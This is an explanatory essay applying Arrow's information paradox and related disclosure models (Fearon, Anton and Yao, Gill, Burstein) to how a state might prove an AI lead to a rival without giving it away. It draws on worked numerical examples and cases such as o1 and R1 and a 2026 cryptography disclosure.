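# Arrow's information paradox and the disclosure of AI capabilities to a rival state

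## What Arrow's paradox is and how it applies to AI capabilities

Arrow's information paradox is that a buyer cannot value a piece of information until he has it, but by then he has acquired it without paying. The American economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) while explaining why private firms invest too little in invention. Economists and lawyers have since used it mainly to think about inventors and companies that want to sell an idea without giving it away.

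States face a similar problem. A government whose laboratories lead in artificial intelligence may want to convince a rival of that lead, because the rival may then accept terms it would otherwise refuse. The rival has good reason to doubt a claim made without evidence, but evidence strong enough to remove the doubt may also teach the rival how to catch up.

### Arrow's argument

Arrow concluded that perfect competition does not lead an economy to spend the right amount on invention, which he understood broadly as the production of knowledge. Economists already knew that competition can fail where goods are indivisible, where owners cannot keep the benefits of what they own, and where outcomes are uncertain. Arrow argued that invention has all three problems.

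Information is indivisible: a manufacturer needs the whole of a new process whether it makes a hundred units or a million. It is also cheap to pass on. If passing it on cost nothing, an efficient economy would give it to everyone free, but then nobody would have a financial reason to produce it. An owner who tries to sell it soon faces competition from his own customers, any of whom can reproduce it at little or no cost. He can instead keep it for his own business, but other people might have made better use of it.

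Law helps to some extent, because a patent lets an owner charge for information much as he would for other property. But Arrow called legal property "only a partial barrier", because it is very hard to define an item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. He also observed that productive use of information is "bound to reveal it, at least in part". Employees who change firms spread it further.

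The paradox concerns the buyer's side of the market. Arrow wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has no need to pay. He noted an exception for sellers who keep property rights in the use of the information. They can show it safely because the buyer still may not use it without paying. The paradox is therefore more severe where the law protects those rights less. When rights are incomplete, buyers must decide on poorer grounds, such as the past value of similar information.

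Arrow cited an earlier article by Nelson (1959), *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, as an analysis from a similar point of view. Both men were associated with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. Arrow (1955), in *Economic Aspects of Military Research and Development*, had already treated the development of new military equipment as an economic service like those traded in private markets. The historian Hounshell (1997) traces Nelson's article and Arrow's chapter to RAND's project on the economics of research and development. In his view, they owed more to the alarm over Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, than to the project's case studies. Arrow was thus writing in a setting shaped by rivalry between states. But Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, recalled that he and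 Arrow had approached the subject largely through the theory of market failure, and the purchaser in Arrow's chapter is an ordinary market participant.

*Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on game theory, gives an example in which the buyer is an enemy. Someone offers to sell a set of names to the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB will not buy names it has not verified, and it has no reason to pay for names it has already heard, since it cannot forget them if the deal falls through. Keeping the names hidden does not help the seller, because buyers who cannot tell good information from bad will offer only an average price, and the people with the best information, who would lose most at that price, leave the market.

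### Why a rival discounts a state's word

States often keep their strength secret, but bargaining gives them a reason to reveal it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) reasoned that because war is costly, two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that each government has private information about its own capabilities and willingness to fight.

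In his numerical example, two states are dividing $100, and each would lose $20 by going to war. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give $80 to both. More generally, a state that puts its chance of winning at *p* will refuse anything below 100*p* − 20 dollars, and its opponent, with an estimate of *r*, will refuse anything below 100*r* − 20. A settlement therefore exists only if *p* + *r* is at most 1.4. Accurate estimates would add up to 1, well within that limit. A state whose rival underrates it can therefore gain by correcting the mistake, and the rival may gain too.

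Simply telling the rival does not work. Fearon considered a state that can announce how hard it would resist before its opponent decides how much to demand. If the announcement carries no penalty and a fierce one would lead the opponent to demand less, every state would make the fierce announcement, whatever its real strength. The opponent knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and demands what it would have demanded anyway. Repeated dealings can soften this result by giving a state a reputation to protect. Otherwise, the opponent learns from a signal only if a weaker or less determined state might not wish to send it.

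States have reasons to conceal their capabilities as well as to exaggerate them. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. If Russia had known as much, it might have offered terms that Japan would have accepted. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them how good its troops were, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to succeed.

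Japan's position in 1904 is close to that of Arrow's seller, because the information that would have been persuasive was also the information that was valuable. Fearon was writing about war and did not make this comparison himself. AI adds a further obstacle, because outsiders have little evidence of a country's capabilities. Satellite photographs can show a rival how many data centres a country has built, but reveal very little about what the systems inside can do.

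### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, State A has a model that does AI research unusually well: it proposes experiments, writes the code for them and finds improvements that A's own researchers had missed. A estimates its lead, the time a rival would need to match the capability without any disclosure, at nine months. A wants State B to accept a limit on training new models, but B suspects a bluff. A country with a small lead, or none, would also want its competitor to slow down, so B cannot infer the size of A's lead from the request.

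A model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. An API is an interface that lets outsiders send a model questions and receive answers without getting its weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher.

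*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, lists weights and research ideas as the main secrets in the field. Someone who obtains the weights can use the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. The paper treats security against the most capable states as implausible and recommends defending against terrorists and disloyal insiders instead. If that is right, A's estimate of nine months should already allow for whatever B's spies are likely to steal. Otherwise A would be guarding a lead it does not have, and would overestimate the harm of disclosure by including things B was going to learn anyway.

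### How a disclosure differs from a sale

A seller of information intends to hand it over once paid. A, the discloser, wants B, the rival, to believe something about A's capabilities without handing anything over. This ought to make A's position easier than an inventor's. The buyer of a manufacturing process must eventually receive the process, but B could become convinced that A's model is good without ever learning how A built it.

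A is in a harder position than a seller who receives money and can then stop worrying about what the buyer does next. B would offer a concession or restraint in return, here by keeping its training under the limit for months or years, and it could stop whenever it liked. No court can order B to keep the bargain or bar it from using what it saw. Expropriation, which in a market means using disclosed information without paying for it, here means using it without conceding anything. B could do this by learning from the talks and leaving without a deal. It could also sign, wait, and break the limit once it had got what it needed from the information.

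B is also an adversary, so when it copies from A, A loses part of the lead that gave B a reason to negotiate. An inventor whose customer copies the idea, by contrast, loses the price and perhaps some later sales. Arrow was concerned with the efficiency of a whole economy. He could count easy copying as an advantage once the information exists, because more people then benefit from it, but A cannot count B's benefit as an advantage. B also has a reason to act unconvinced whatever A shows it, since A may respond to continued doubt by showing more evidence.

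Even if State B believes State A's claim, it may not make a concession. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning enough power to override another state's sovereignty, and that wants to signal beforehand that it would not use the advantage in that way. The danger in that model is that a frightened rival attacks preventively. This is roughly the reverse of Fearon's problem, where a state wants to look ready to fight. A may face both problems. If it proves its strength but gives B no reason to trust its intentions, B could decide that a limit on training would only make its own inferiority permanent, and might race harder or turn to sabotage. Once B believes the claim, A's terms have to be better for B than those alternatives. Otherwise, A has given away information for nothing, however convincing its evidence was.

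### Overlap between evidence and means

The more the evidence for A's capability overlaps with the information needed to reproduce it, the more A faces Arrow's problem. In the KGB case the overlap is complete, because the KGB must have the names to check them, and the names are all it wants. The seller can at most reveal a few names as a sample of the rest, a kind of partial disclosure that economists have modelled formally.

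*NDAI Agreements* (2025), a paper on how inventors might disclose ideas safely, illustrates the paradox with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Harrison could not explain his invention without risking its loss. But a navy can test a chronometer without opening the case. It takes the clock on a voyage, uses it to calculate the ship's longitude, and compares the result with the known position of the port where the ship arrives. A good result is strong evidence that the clock keeps time but reveals very little about how to make one, so the risk to Harrison came from buyers who insisted on seeing the mechanism.

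AI capabilities fall between the list of names and the clock, depending on what A chooses to show. If A gave B the weights, B could run the model and resolve its doubts, but it would also have the model. The leakage, which is the part of the lead that a disclosure gives away, would be close to the full nine months. A bare announcement would leak almost nothing, but it would persuade nobody. API access falls in between, because B could ask the model its own questions and check the answers, but could also keep the answers for distillation. Suppose such a trial let B match the model in six months instead of nine. A would lose three months of its lead whether or not B then agreed to the limit. If A thought B had a 50% chance of agreeing, the trial would make sense only if the limit were worth more to A than six months of lead.

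Some leakage is hard to avoid even when A reveals nothing about the model's design. Arrow gave the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to be resistant to high heat. Another inventor who hears of this and starts to examine chemically related metals is already using the discovery. Similarly, once B believes that A's model exists, B knows that the goal is achievable and can move money and people towards it. Test procedures can also help B. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the government institutes that test AI systems for safety, points out that many evaluations depend on special methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities from a model. Sharing these methods could help others misuse existing or future models.

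A's case is harder than most because its model does AI research. The developer of a translation system can prove its quality by showing translations, which are of limited use to someone trying to build better AI. The obvious way for A to prove that its model does excellent AI research is to show B some of that research, which B could then use.

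## How much to disclose: what the economic models prescribe

State A could show B only part of its model's research and ask B to believe in the rest. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much firms and inventors should disclose in the same position. Their models differ in who rewards the discloser and in what stops someone with little to offer from making the same disclosure.

### Publishing knowledge to convince investors

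Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, studied firms that compete in research and development. One firm knows something that improves its chance of innovating and wants to finance the work by issuing new shares. If it explains its prospects to investors, it also reveals them to competitors, but if investors don't know about those prospects, they will pay less for the shares than the shares are worth. Bhattacharya and Ritter had described this problem in an earlier abstract of the same title (1980).

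In the model, the firm publishes part of what it knows. Investors who read the publication think better of the firm and pay more for its shares, so it raises capital more cheaply. Competitors read it too and become more likely to innovate, so the firm faces stronger competition.

Because publishing is costly, the firm holds back some of its knowledge, and investors have to infer how much. They can infer this only if a firm that knew less would not have found it worthwhile to publish as much. Bhattacharya and Ritter showed that a stable relation between what firms know and what they publish exists under a broad range of conditions.

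The firm wants to convince investors, who are different from the competitors who can copy from it. For State A, B is both the audience it wants to convince and the rival that can copy from it. A's position would be closer to the firm's if it wanted to impress allies, although it could brief allies in private.

### Revealing everything and relying on a threat

In *Expropriation and inventions*, Anton and Yao (1994) consider an inventor who reveals his whole idea before anyone has paid for it. The idea is either valuable or worthless, and at the start only he knows which. He cannot demonstrate it without giving it away, and no law protects it. Two firms compete in the market where the idea would be useful.

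The inventor shows the idea to one of the firms, which then knows what the idea is worth but can also use it for free. The inventor can still bargain because he could tell the other firm. A firm earns a monopoly profit if it alone has the idea, but only a smaller duopoly profit if both firms have it. The firm that has seen the idea therefore offers the inventor a payment designed to keep him from telling its competitor.

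Anton and Yao call this their blackmail model. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005) explains why the threat is credible. Suppose a monopolist would earn 100 and each duopolist 30 (the figures are invented). The uninformed firm would gain 30 by learning the idea, so it would pay the inventor almost that much. If the informed firm offers him only 10, he does better by going to its competitor. The informed firm therefore has to offer roughly 30, which still leaves it with 70. An inventor who received nothing might also talk out of spite, but spite would not explain why he would turn down a small offer. The uninformed firm has reason to be suspicious because it has not seen the idea, but Anton and Yao show that it can write a contract that only an inventor with a real idea would accept.

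An inventor with almost no money can earn a substantial amount this way. Wealth can even hurt him, because it gives the informed firm more room to write a contract that neutralises the threat. The threat also depends on duopoly being profitable. If two firms with the same idea would compete their profits away, the uninformed firm has no reason to pay for the idea.

### Revealing a part and posting a bond

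In *The Sale of Ideas* (2002), Anton and Yao let the inventor choose how much to reveal. He now has a bond, meaning something of value that he stands to lose. Two firms that want to develop a new product are the potential buyers. The model uses four quantities:

- θ (theta) is the seller's know-how, measured as the probability that a firm with all of it will develop the product successfully.
- α (alpha) is what the buyers already have, measured in the same way. Each would succeed with probability α without the seller's help.
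- Π (capital pi) is the monopoly profit of a firm that succeeds alone. A firm that fails earns nothing, and if both succeed, competition leaves neither with a profit.
- L is the bond, the most that the seller can lose under a contract.

Only the seller knows θ. He begins by disclosing an amount *d* of his know-how, which both buyers can use freely. Each buyer then offers a contract that sets one payment to the seller if that buyer earns the monopoly profit and another if it does not. The payment for failure can be negative, meaning the seller pays the buyer, but he never pays more than L. The seller accepts one offer and reveals the rest of his know-how to that buyer only.

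The contracts depend on profit because outsiders can verify it. Outsiders cannot easily verify how much know-how the buyer received, since the buyer could plausibly say it had already thought of the idea.

Suppose for now that the buyers have worked out θ. The buyer that wins the contract succeeds alone with probability θ(1 − *d*), and a buyer that loses it succeeds alone with probability *d*(1 − θ). The difference is θ − *d*, so winning is worth (θ − *d*)Π more than losing, and competition makes both buyers offer that much. Each piece of know-how the seller discloses therefore lowers his income. He would prefer to disclose nothing new and earn (θ − α)Π, but then the buyers would have no reason to believe him.

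To find out how much he must disclose, Anton and Yao look for a rule under which no seller gains by posing as another. A seller who accepts a contract in effect hands over L for certain and receives a prize if the buyer succeeds alone. His chance of the prize is proportional to his true know-how, whatever he pretended. If V(θ) is the expected payoff of an honest seller, the prize is worth V(θ) + L to him on average. Nobody gains by posing as someone else if the ratio of V(θ) + L to θ is the same for all sellers. A seller who knows no more than the buyers, with θ = α, has nothing to sell and must earn zero, so the ratio is L/α. It follows that

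V(θ) = (θ − α)L/α.

Since the payoff also equals θ minus the disclosure, multiplied by Π, the equilibrium disclosure is

φ(θ) = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ))θ.

Both formulas hold when αΠ exceeds L. The seller captures a share L/(αΠ) of the (θ − α)Π he could have earned if the buyers had known his worth from the start.

#### A worked example

Let Π = 100, α = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. The seller could earn at most (0.8 − 0.2) × 100 = 60. With a bond of 10, he discloses 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 and earns 30. With a bond of 5, he discloses 0.65 and earns 15.

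| Bond (L) | Know-how disclosed | Expected payoff | Share of the possible 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost 0.80 | Almost 0 | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 15 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 30 | 50% |
| 15 | 0.35 | 45 | 75% |
| Just under 20 | Just over 0.20 | Just under 60 | Almost 100% |

When the bond is 10 and the seller discloses 0.50, the contract pays him 90 if the buyer succeeds alone; otherwise he loses his bond. The buyer succeeds alone with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the seller expects 0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 10 = 30.

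A seller with know-how of only 0.6 could also disclose 0.50 and accept the same contract. The buyer would then succeed alone with probability 0.3, and the seller would expect 0.3 × 90 − 0.7 × 10 = 20. He would also expect 20 if he honestly disclosed 0.40, so he is indifferent between imitation and honesty. Anton and Yao show that slightly different contracts would make him strictly prefer honesty. A seller with know-how below 0.5 cannot imitate, because he does not have 0.50 to disclose.

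The bond does much to deter sellers from overstating their know-how. Without it, buyers who took a disclosure of 0.50 as a sign of 0.8 would offer 75 for success and nothing for failure, which is again worth 30 to an honest seller. But the seller with 0.6 could imitate him and expect 0.3 × 75 = 22.5, more than the 20 he gets by being honest. Sellers with less know-how would keep imitating those with more, and buyers would stop believing the signal.

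An honest seller in this model often loses his bond through no fault of his own, because the buyer may fail or its competitor may also succeed. In the example, he loses it 60% of the time. The bond still separates honest sellers from those who exaggerate, because exaggerators lose it more often.

Raising Π does not raise the seller's earnings. If Π doubles to 200 and the bond stays at 10, he could in principle earn 120, but he still earns 30. The higher profit makes imitation more tempting, so he has to disclose 0.65 instead of 0.50 to remain believable. If the same holds for AI, a state whose capability becomes more valuable would need a larger bond to avoid disclosing more.

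### Assumptions that fail between rival states

Anton and Yao remove property rights in knowledge from their model, but they keep contracts. Someone has to make the buyer pay 90 when it succeeds and the seller give up 10 when it does not. States A and B have no court that could enforce either payment, so they are worse off than two firms in an industry where patents are useless.

A contract between them would also need an outcome that both sides could verify, the way a firm's profit can be checked in its accounts. The nearest equivalent for A would be how fast its AI research advances over the next year, but A controls most of the evidence about that. It could hide or fake progress, and letting B check would disclose more.

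If B has no way of seizing a bond, L is zero, and under the formula A should disclose everything and expect nothing in return. This may be too pessimistic, because it depends on the buyers' fear that a seller has nothing of value. Bhattacharya and Ritter's model does not need a bond, partly because, as Anton and Yao point out, even the least knowledgeable firm in it knows something valuable. Anton and Yao also give a formula for the case where buyers are sure of some minimum. If everyone in the example knew that the seller had at least 0.4, he could disclose 0.40 with no bond and earn 40 of the possible 60. B may have similar knowledge about A. If A's companies already sell capable models, B can rule out that A has nothing, and A only has to prove how much more it has. But the seller's 40 comes from a contractual share in the buyer's profit, which A could not enforce. Whether a state could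 stake something that needs no court, such as its reputation, is a separate question.

The seller also gains from competition between the buyers. In the example with a bond of 10, half of the seller's 30 comes from what his remaining know-how is worth to the winning buyer, and the other half from what that buyer would lose if its competitor got the know-how instead. B is not bidding against anyone for A's research.

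Anton and Yao do consider a single buyer, assuming the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He still earns 30. Whatever his know-how, he offers the same terms, under which the buyer pays him 40 for success and he loses his bond for failure. The amount he discloses beforehand doesn't affect his earnings, because he will reveal everything to this buyer in the end. A does not intend to hand over the rest of its research, so whatever it shows B is a real loss.

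The last assumption is that know-how is divisible. The seller can release any amount, each piece is useful by itself, and a seller who knows more knows everything that a less knowledgeable seller knows. Some AI knowledge is like this, since A could show B one improvement to a training method and keep ten others. Weights are not, because a fraction of them would be of little use as a sample. A single research finding can also suggest several others, so A may give away more than it intended. And disclosing a finding doesn't prove A's claim that its model makes such findings, because B may suspect that human researchers in State A did the work.

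### Threatening to release the capability

The blackmail model requires no bond, which makes it attractive to a state that has none to offer. State A would show State B everything, then demand a concession and threaten to publish the capability or give it to a third country, State C, if B refuses.

This is a bad plan for A as it stands. The inventor in the model has no use for his idea except to sell it, so he loses little by revealing it. But A would give up its entire nine-month lead over B before the threat could work. Carrying out the threat would then hurt B by ending its advantage over C, but A would lose its own advantage over C too.

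The threat to sell to C is more credible, for the same reason as in the model: C would give A money or political support in return. Publishing the capability would earn A nothing, so B could reasonably see a threat to publish as spite. In the market, however, a threat to go public can be useful. Anton and Yao found that a seller who shows part of his idea to one buyer in private can earn as much as he would by disclosing it to both, because he could still announce it publicly and start a bidding contest. This works only if he has kept part of the idea back to auction, which a state that publishes everything has not done.

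North Korea tried something similar with missiles. In 1999 it demanded $1 billion from Israel to stop a planned sale of missile technology to Iran and other enemies of Israel, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Israel Hayom's *North Korea tried to extort $1B from Israel* (2018). A North Korean diplomat who later defected told the Journal that the Israelis refused, then offered food aid, and that the talks failed. At talks with the United States in Kuala Lumpur in July 2000, North Korea wanted $1 billion a year to end its missile exports, and the Americans again refused, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-N. Korea Talks End in Stalemate*. Robert Einhorn, the American negotiator, objected to paying a country to stop something it should not be doing, but the Arms Control Association records that he offered to move step by step towards normal economic relations.

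In April 2003 North Korea told American diplomats in Beijing that it had nuclear weapons and threatened to transfer them to other countries or to "display them", according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology*. Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that threats would not intimidate the United States into concessions (PBS 2003).

None of these demands produced the payment North Korea wanted, although it had a financial reason to carry out its threat to sell missiles. Governments have a reason to refuse that the firms in the model lack. Paying once may invite the same demand from others, or from the same country a year later. An annual payment partly reduces the risk of another demand from the same country, because the payer can stop if the exports resume. B's concession would work similarly, since B could drop the limit on training if A let third countries have the capability.

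A threat to release a dangerous AI model to everyone would be even harder to believe, because criminals and hostile states would receive it too and A could not take it back. In June 2026 the US government blocked a model made by the American company Anthropic because it feared the model could help with cyberattacks. Two weeks later it let the company supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported that the permission came in a letter from the Commerce Department. A government that hesitates to let its own companies use a model could not easily convince a rival that it would give the model to the whole world.

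### Disclosing to a competitor

Some economists have modelled firms that disclose knowledge to a competitor in order to change its behaviour. Such disclosure is closer to A's purpose than a sale is.

*Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (Anton and Yao, 2003) models a firm that has invented a new product and knows its production cost, which its competitor does not know. The firm applies for a patent and decides how much of its production method to describe. It can describe a method worse than its own but not a better one. If a court later strikes the patent down, the competitor can enter the market and use what it has read.

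The competitor will produce less if it thinks the inventor has low costs, so the inventor wants to look strong. Anton and Yao found that strong firms can prove their strength by disclosing more than a weaker firm would find worthwhile. Strong firms still hold back a great deal, even when the patent is likely to survive. When some firms disclose everything, they are the less capable ones. If the competitor has production knowledge of its own, a firm with a minor invention has little to lose by describing it in full.

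This depends on the competitor responding to strength by holding back, but B might race harder or feel threatened. The other models do not have that problem, because a seller always gains when buyers think more highly of his idea.

Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, looked at a firm that is ahead in a research race and can publish its interim results to persuade a follower to give up. Publishing shows the follower that the leader means to continue, but it also helps the follower catch up. If the leader's result has a quality of 0.8, the follower's has a quality of 0.4, and reading the publication closes half the gap, the follower moves up to 0.6.

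Gill found that the leader's best choice depends on the cost of finishing the project and how strongly the firms would compete afterwards. If finishing is cheap and competition is not too strong, the follower will continue whatever it learns, so the leader discloses nothing. If finishing is very expensive, disclosure makes the follower quit, so the leader can publish whenever it intends to continue. If the cost is between these extremes and competition is weak, the leader often publishes promising results but keeps excellent ones secret, because those would help the follower too much.

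A government that considers advanced AI essential to its security is likely to resemble the follower that keeps competing whatever it learns. Evidence of A's lead is therefore unlikely to make such a rival abandon AI, although it may still persuade B to accept a limit that binds both sides. If leaders tend to hide their best findings, as in Gill's model, B also cannot conclude from A's silence that A has nothing.

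Even an announcement without technical detail can encourage a rival to invest or deter it. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, modelled a leading firm that announces a pending patent. The follower learns that the leader has succeeded, and the more similar the two firms' projects are, the more optimistic this makes the follower about its own research. The announcement can encourage the follower to invest if the projects are very similar, but can deter it if they are not closely related. Angenendt and Ganglmair then examined press releases about patent applications by American firms. As they had predicted, announcements were more common in industries where firms' research was less similar, and where firms tend to cut back when a competitor expands.

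Their result is unfavorable for A. The follower holds back because it might infringe the leader's patent, which B need not worry about. The leader's success also encourages the follower, and this effect does not depend on patents. It should be strong in AI if laboratories in both countries train similar models with similar methods, since a success in one country is then good evidence that the same approach will work in the other.

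### How much a disclosure proves without a contract

A cannot use the formula for φ(θ) to calculate how many months of its lead to give away, because the formula depends on bidding and contracts that A and B do not have. Even without them, a disclosure can signal how much A knows, because a state cannot give away knowledge it does not have. B should therefore believe that A knows at least as much as it has disclosed.

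Suppose A hands over findings that would save B four months. B can now rule out that A's lead was only three months, since a state with that lead would not have had four months' worth of findings to give. But a state with a five-month lead could have made the same disclosure. To believe that A's lead was nine months, B needs a reason to think that a state with a five-month lead would not have done so.

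In Anton and Yao's model, the bond gives a seller a reason not to exaggerate, because a seller who exaggerates is more likely to lose it. For states, the reason could be the lead that remains after the disclosure. If a state with a five-month lead gives away four months of it, B might overtake that state if the negotiations fail. A, with a nine-month lead, would still be five months ahead after the same disclosure. If the risk of being overtaken would deter the weaker state, a disclosure worth four months is evidence of a lead of more than five.

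The larger the bond A could credibly post, the less it would have to disclose. A could spread the disclosure over several rounds and stop if B gave nothing in return, but the total would still have to be more than a weaker state would risk disclosing. If A can post no bond and nothing else would deter a weaker state from making the same claim, B has no reason to believe that A's lead is larger than what A has already disclosed.

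## What each kind of disclosure gives away

The economic models treat know-how as a quantity, so a seller decides only how much to release. State A must also decide what kind of evidence to show B. A test score, a conversation with the model and a description of its training would persuade B to different degrees and save B different amounts of work.

### Two corrections to the paradox

In *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* (Texas Law Review, 2012), the law professor Michael Burstein argued that Arrow's paradox rests on two assumptions that often fail. One is that anyone who sees information can use it. The other is that information comes in a single piece, like a stock tip, which a person either knows or doesn't.

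Burstein disputed the first assumption. He pointed out that people get information through an object or person that carries it, and the carrier limits what they can learn. An investor who inspects a prototype may learn what the device does without learning how to build one. A biotechnology entrepreneur told Burstein that he gives potential partners free access to his laboratories. They can watch the research tools work, but they could not use them without skills that his scientists have never written down. Software companies deliberately do something similar. The maker of an operating system publishes the commands that other programs need and hides the rest. These limits protect a seller only as long as knowing how to make a product is worth more than knowing what it does.

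Burstein counters the second assumption with the example of a small company that wants a large one to develop its drug. The small company first presents the disease, the biological target and some early test results. Later it shares closely held evidence of how well the drug works, then raw data on effectiveness and toxicity. It usually reveals the chemical structure, which is all a competitor needs to copy the drug, only when the two sides negotiate the final contract. Confidentiality agreements protect the later stages, but the company gives its first presentation before either side has signed anything. Burstein drew such examples from a few interviews in the Boston area. He offered them as proof that the strategies exist and did not claim to know how common they are.

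Both corrections help State A, though less than they help a drug company. API access doesn't reveal a model's weights, much as a visit to a laboratory doesn't reveal what the scientists know. But State B could train its own model on the answers it gets, which is called distillation, whereas a visitor can't build a research tool from the laboratory's results.

Disclosing in layers also fails if outsiders can work out the inner layers from the outer ones, and AI is making that easier. For example, a published security fix partly discloses the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, could work out flaws in the Firefox browser from their fixes before users had received the update.

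### From an announcement to the weights

The least A can disclose is that its model exists. An announcement alone does not prove this, for the reason Fearon gave, and it saves B time only to the extent that B believes it.

Test scores show how well the model performs on different tasks. They persuade B only if B trusts whoever ran the tests, and they give B a level of performance to aim for. Samples of the model's research let B judge the quality for itself and use the findings, but A picks the samples, and people rather than the model may have produced them.

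If A lets B query the model freely through an API, B has less reason to doubt A's claims. A cannot show B only the best answers, and quick replies to hard questions make human help unlikely. However, B could distill the model by training its own on the answers.

Describing the method gives away more than letting B query the model and, at first, proves less. B cannot tell whether the description is honest and complete without trying the method, which could take weeks for small experiments and months for a full training run. By the time B is fully convinced, it has also caught up. Allowing queries is therefore a better way for a state to convince a rival than explaining the method.

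Disclosing the weights gives away the most, but B might still get less use out of the model than A does, because a model that does AI research is worth more to a country that can run more copies. Differences in computing power can be large. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

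### Knowing that something is possible

Seeing that something can be done encourages competitors. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that more runners ran a mile in under four minutes once one of them had shown it was possible. Its examples include AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing the system within seven months of its release, although little public information was available.

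Invented figures can show how the saving arises. Suppose B's nine months consist of one month to become confident enough to commit people and computers, five months of experiments to find a method, and three months for the final training run. B starts the experiments with four candidate methods, exactly one of which works. It thinks each is equally likely to be the right one and tests them one at a time. Each test takes two months, so B needs 2.5 tests, or five months, on average.

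If A announces its model and B believes the announcement, B saves the first month. If A also lets slip a detail that rules out two of the four methods, B needs only 1.5 tests on average, or three months, and saves another two months, twice what the announcement saved. If B were richer, it might test all four methods at once and finish in two months. That would be hard to justify while B doubted that any of them worked, but much easier once it knew that one did.

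Even a better form of proof would help B, because B benefits from the same belief A is trying to create. Disclosure helps B less if B already expects the capability. For example, if B's laboratories are trying to automate AI research themselves, the news that A has done it would change their plans only slightly.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that o1 did better when it spent longer thinking. It did not publish the full method, and it hid the model's complete reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable results and downloadable weights.

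The interval was 130 days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the same figure for R1's lag, using an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. DeepSeek also seems to have needed less computing to train R1 than OpenAI needed for o1. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Other laboratories also released reasoning models within months of o1.

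It is hard to say how much the announcement helped DeepSeek build R1. Competitors learned from it that large-scale reinforcement learning worked and that longer reasoning improved results, which is valuable to anyone choosing between research projects. But OpenAI also let customers use o1, so DeepSeek had more than the announcement to learn from.

DeepSeek was also well prepared. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Epoch AI uses a rough figure of three months for a new training run. A run of that length would have left DeepSeek less than six weeks for everything else, which suggests that it had done much of the groundwork earlier or that its final run was shorter. The announcement probably helped DeepSeek decide which of its existing lines of work to prioritize. A rival without that groundwork would have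 needed longer, even with the same news.

### Announcing a discovery and withholding it

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithm and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They made the statement to get organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, but a rival could read it too.

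A reader could learn from the disclosure that the weaknesses are in the mathematics, that AI models can find them, and that two teams succeeded independently, so the discovery was not a fluke. The companies also said that the official American post-quantum standards were unaffected, which narrows the search.

Outsiders had already narrowed it further. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to post-quantum systems and advised organisations that could not yet switch to use the strongest older algorithms it had approved. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reasoned that the algorithms on the agency's approved list must still be sound. He suspected 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of encryption that the agency had dropped from the list in 2015. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would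 move away from one such curve, P-256, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026). The public therefore had a likely candidate two days before the companies issued their statement, which did not name an algorithm.

A warning is little use unless people know what to replace, so some of this leakage was probably unavoidable. The actions that leaked information also made the warning more believable. Anthropic and OpenAI published no proof, but they brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and browser makers changed their plans. Few companies would spend that much to support a bluff. State A could likewise make an announcement more credible by acting on it, but B would then search A's actions for clues.

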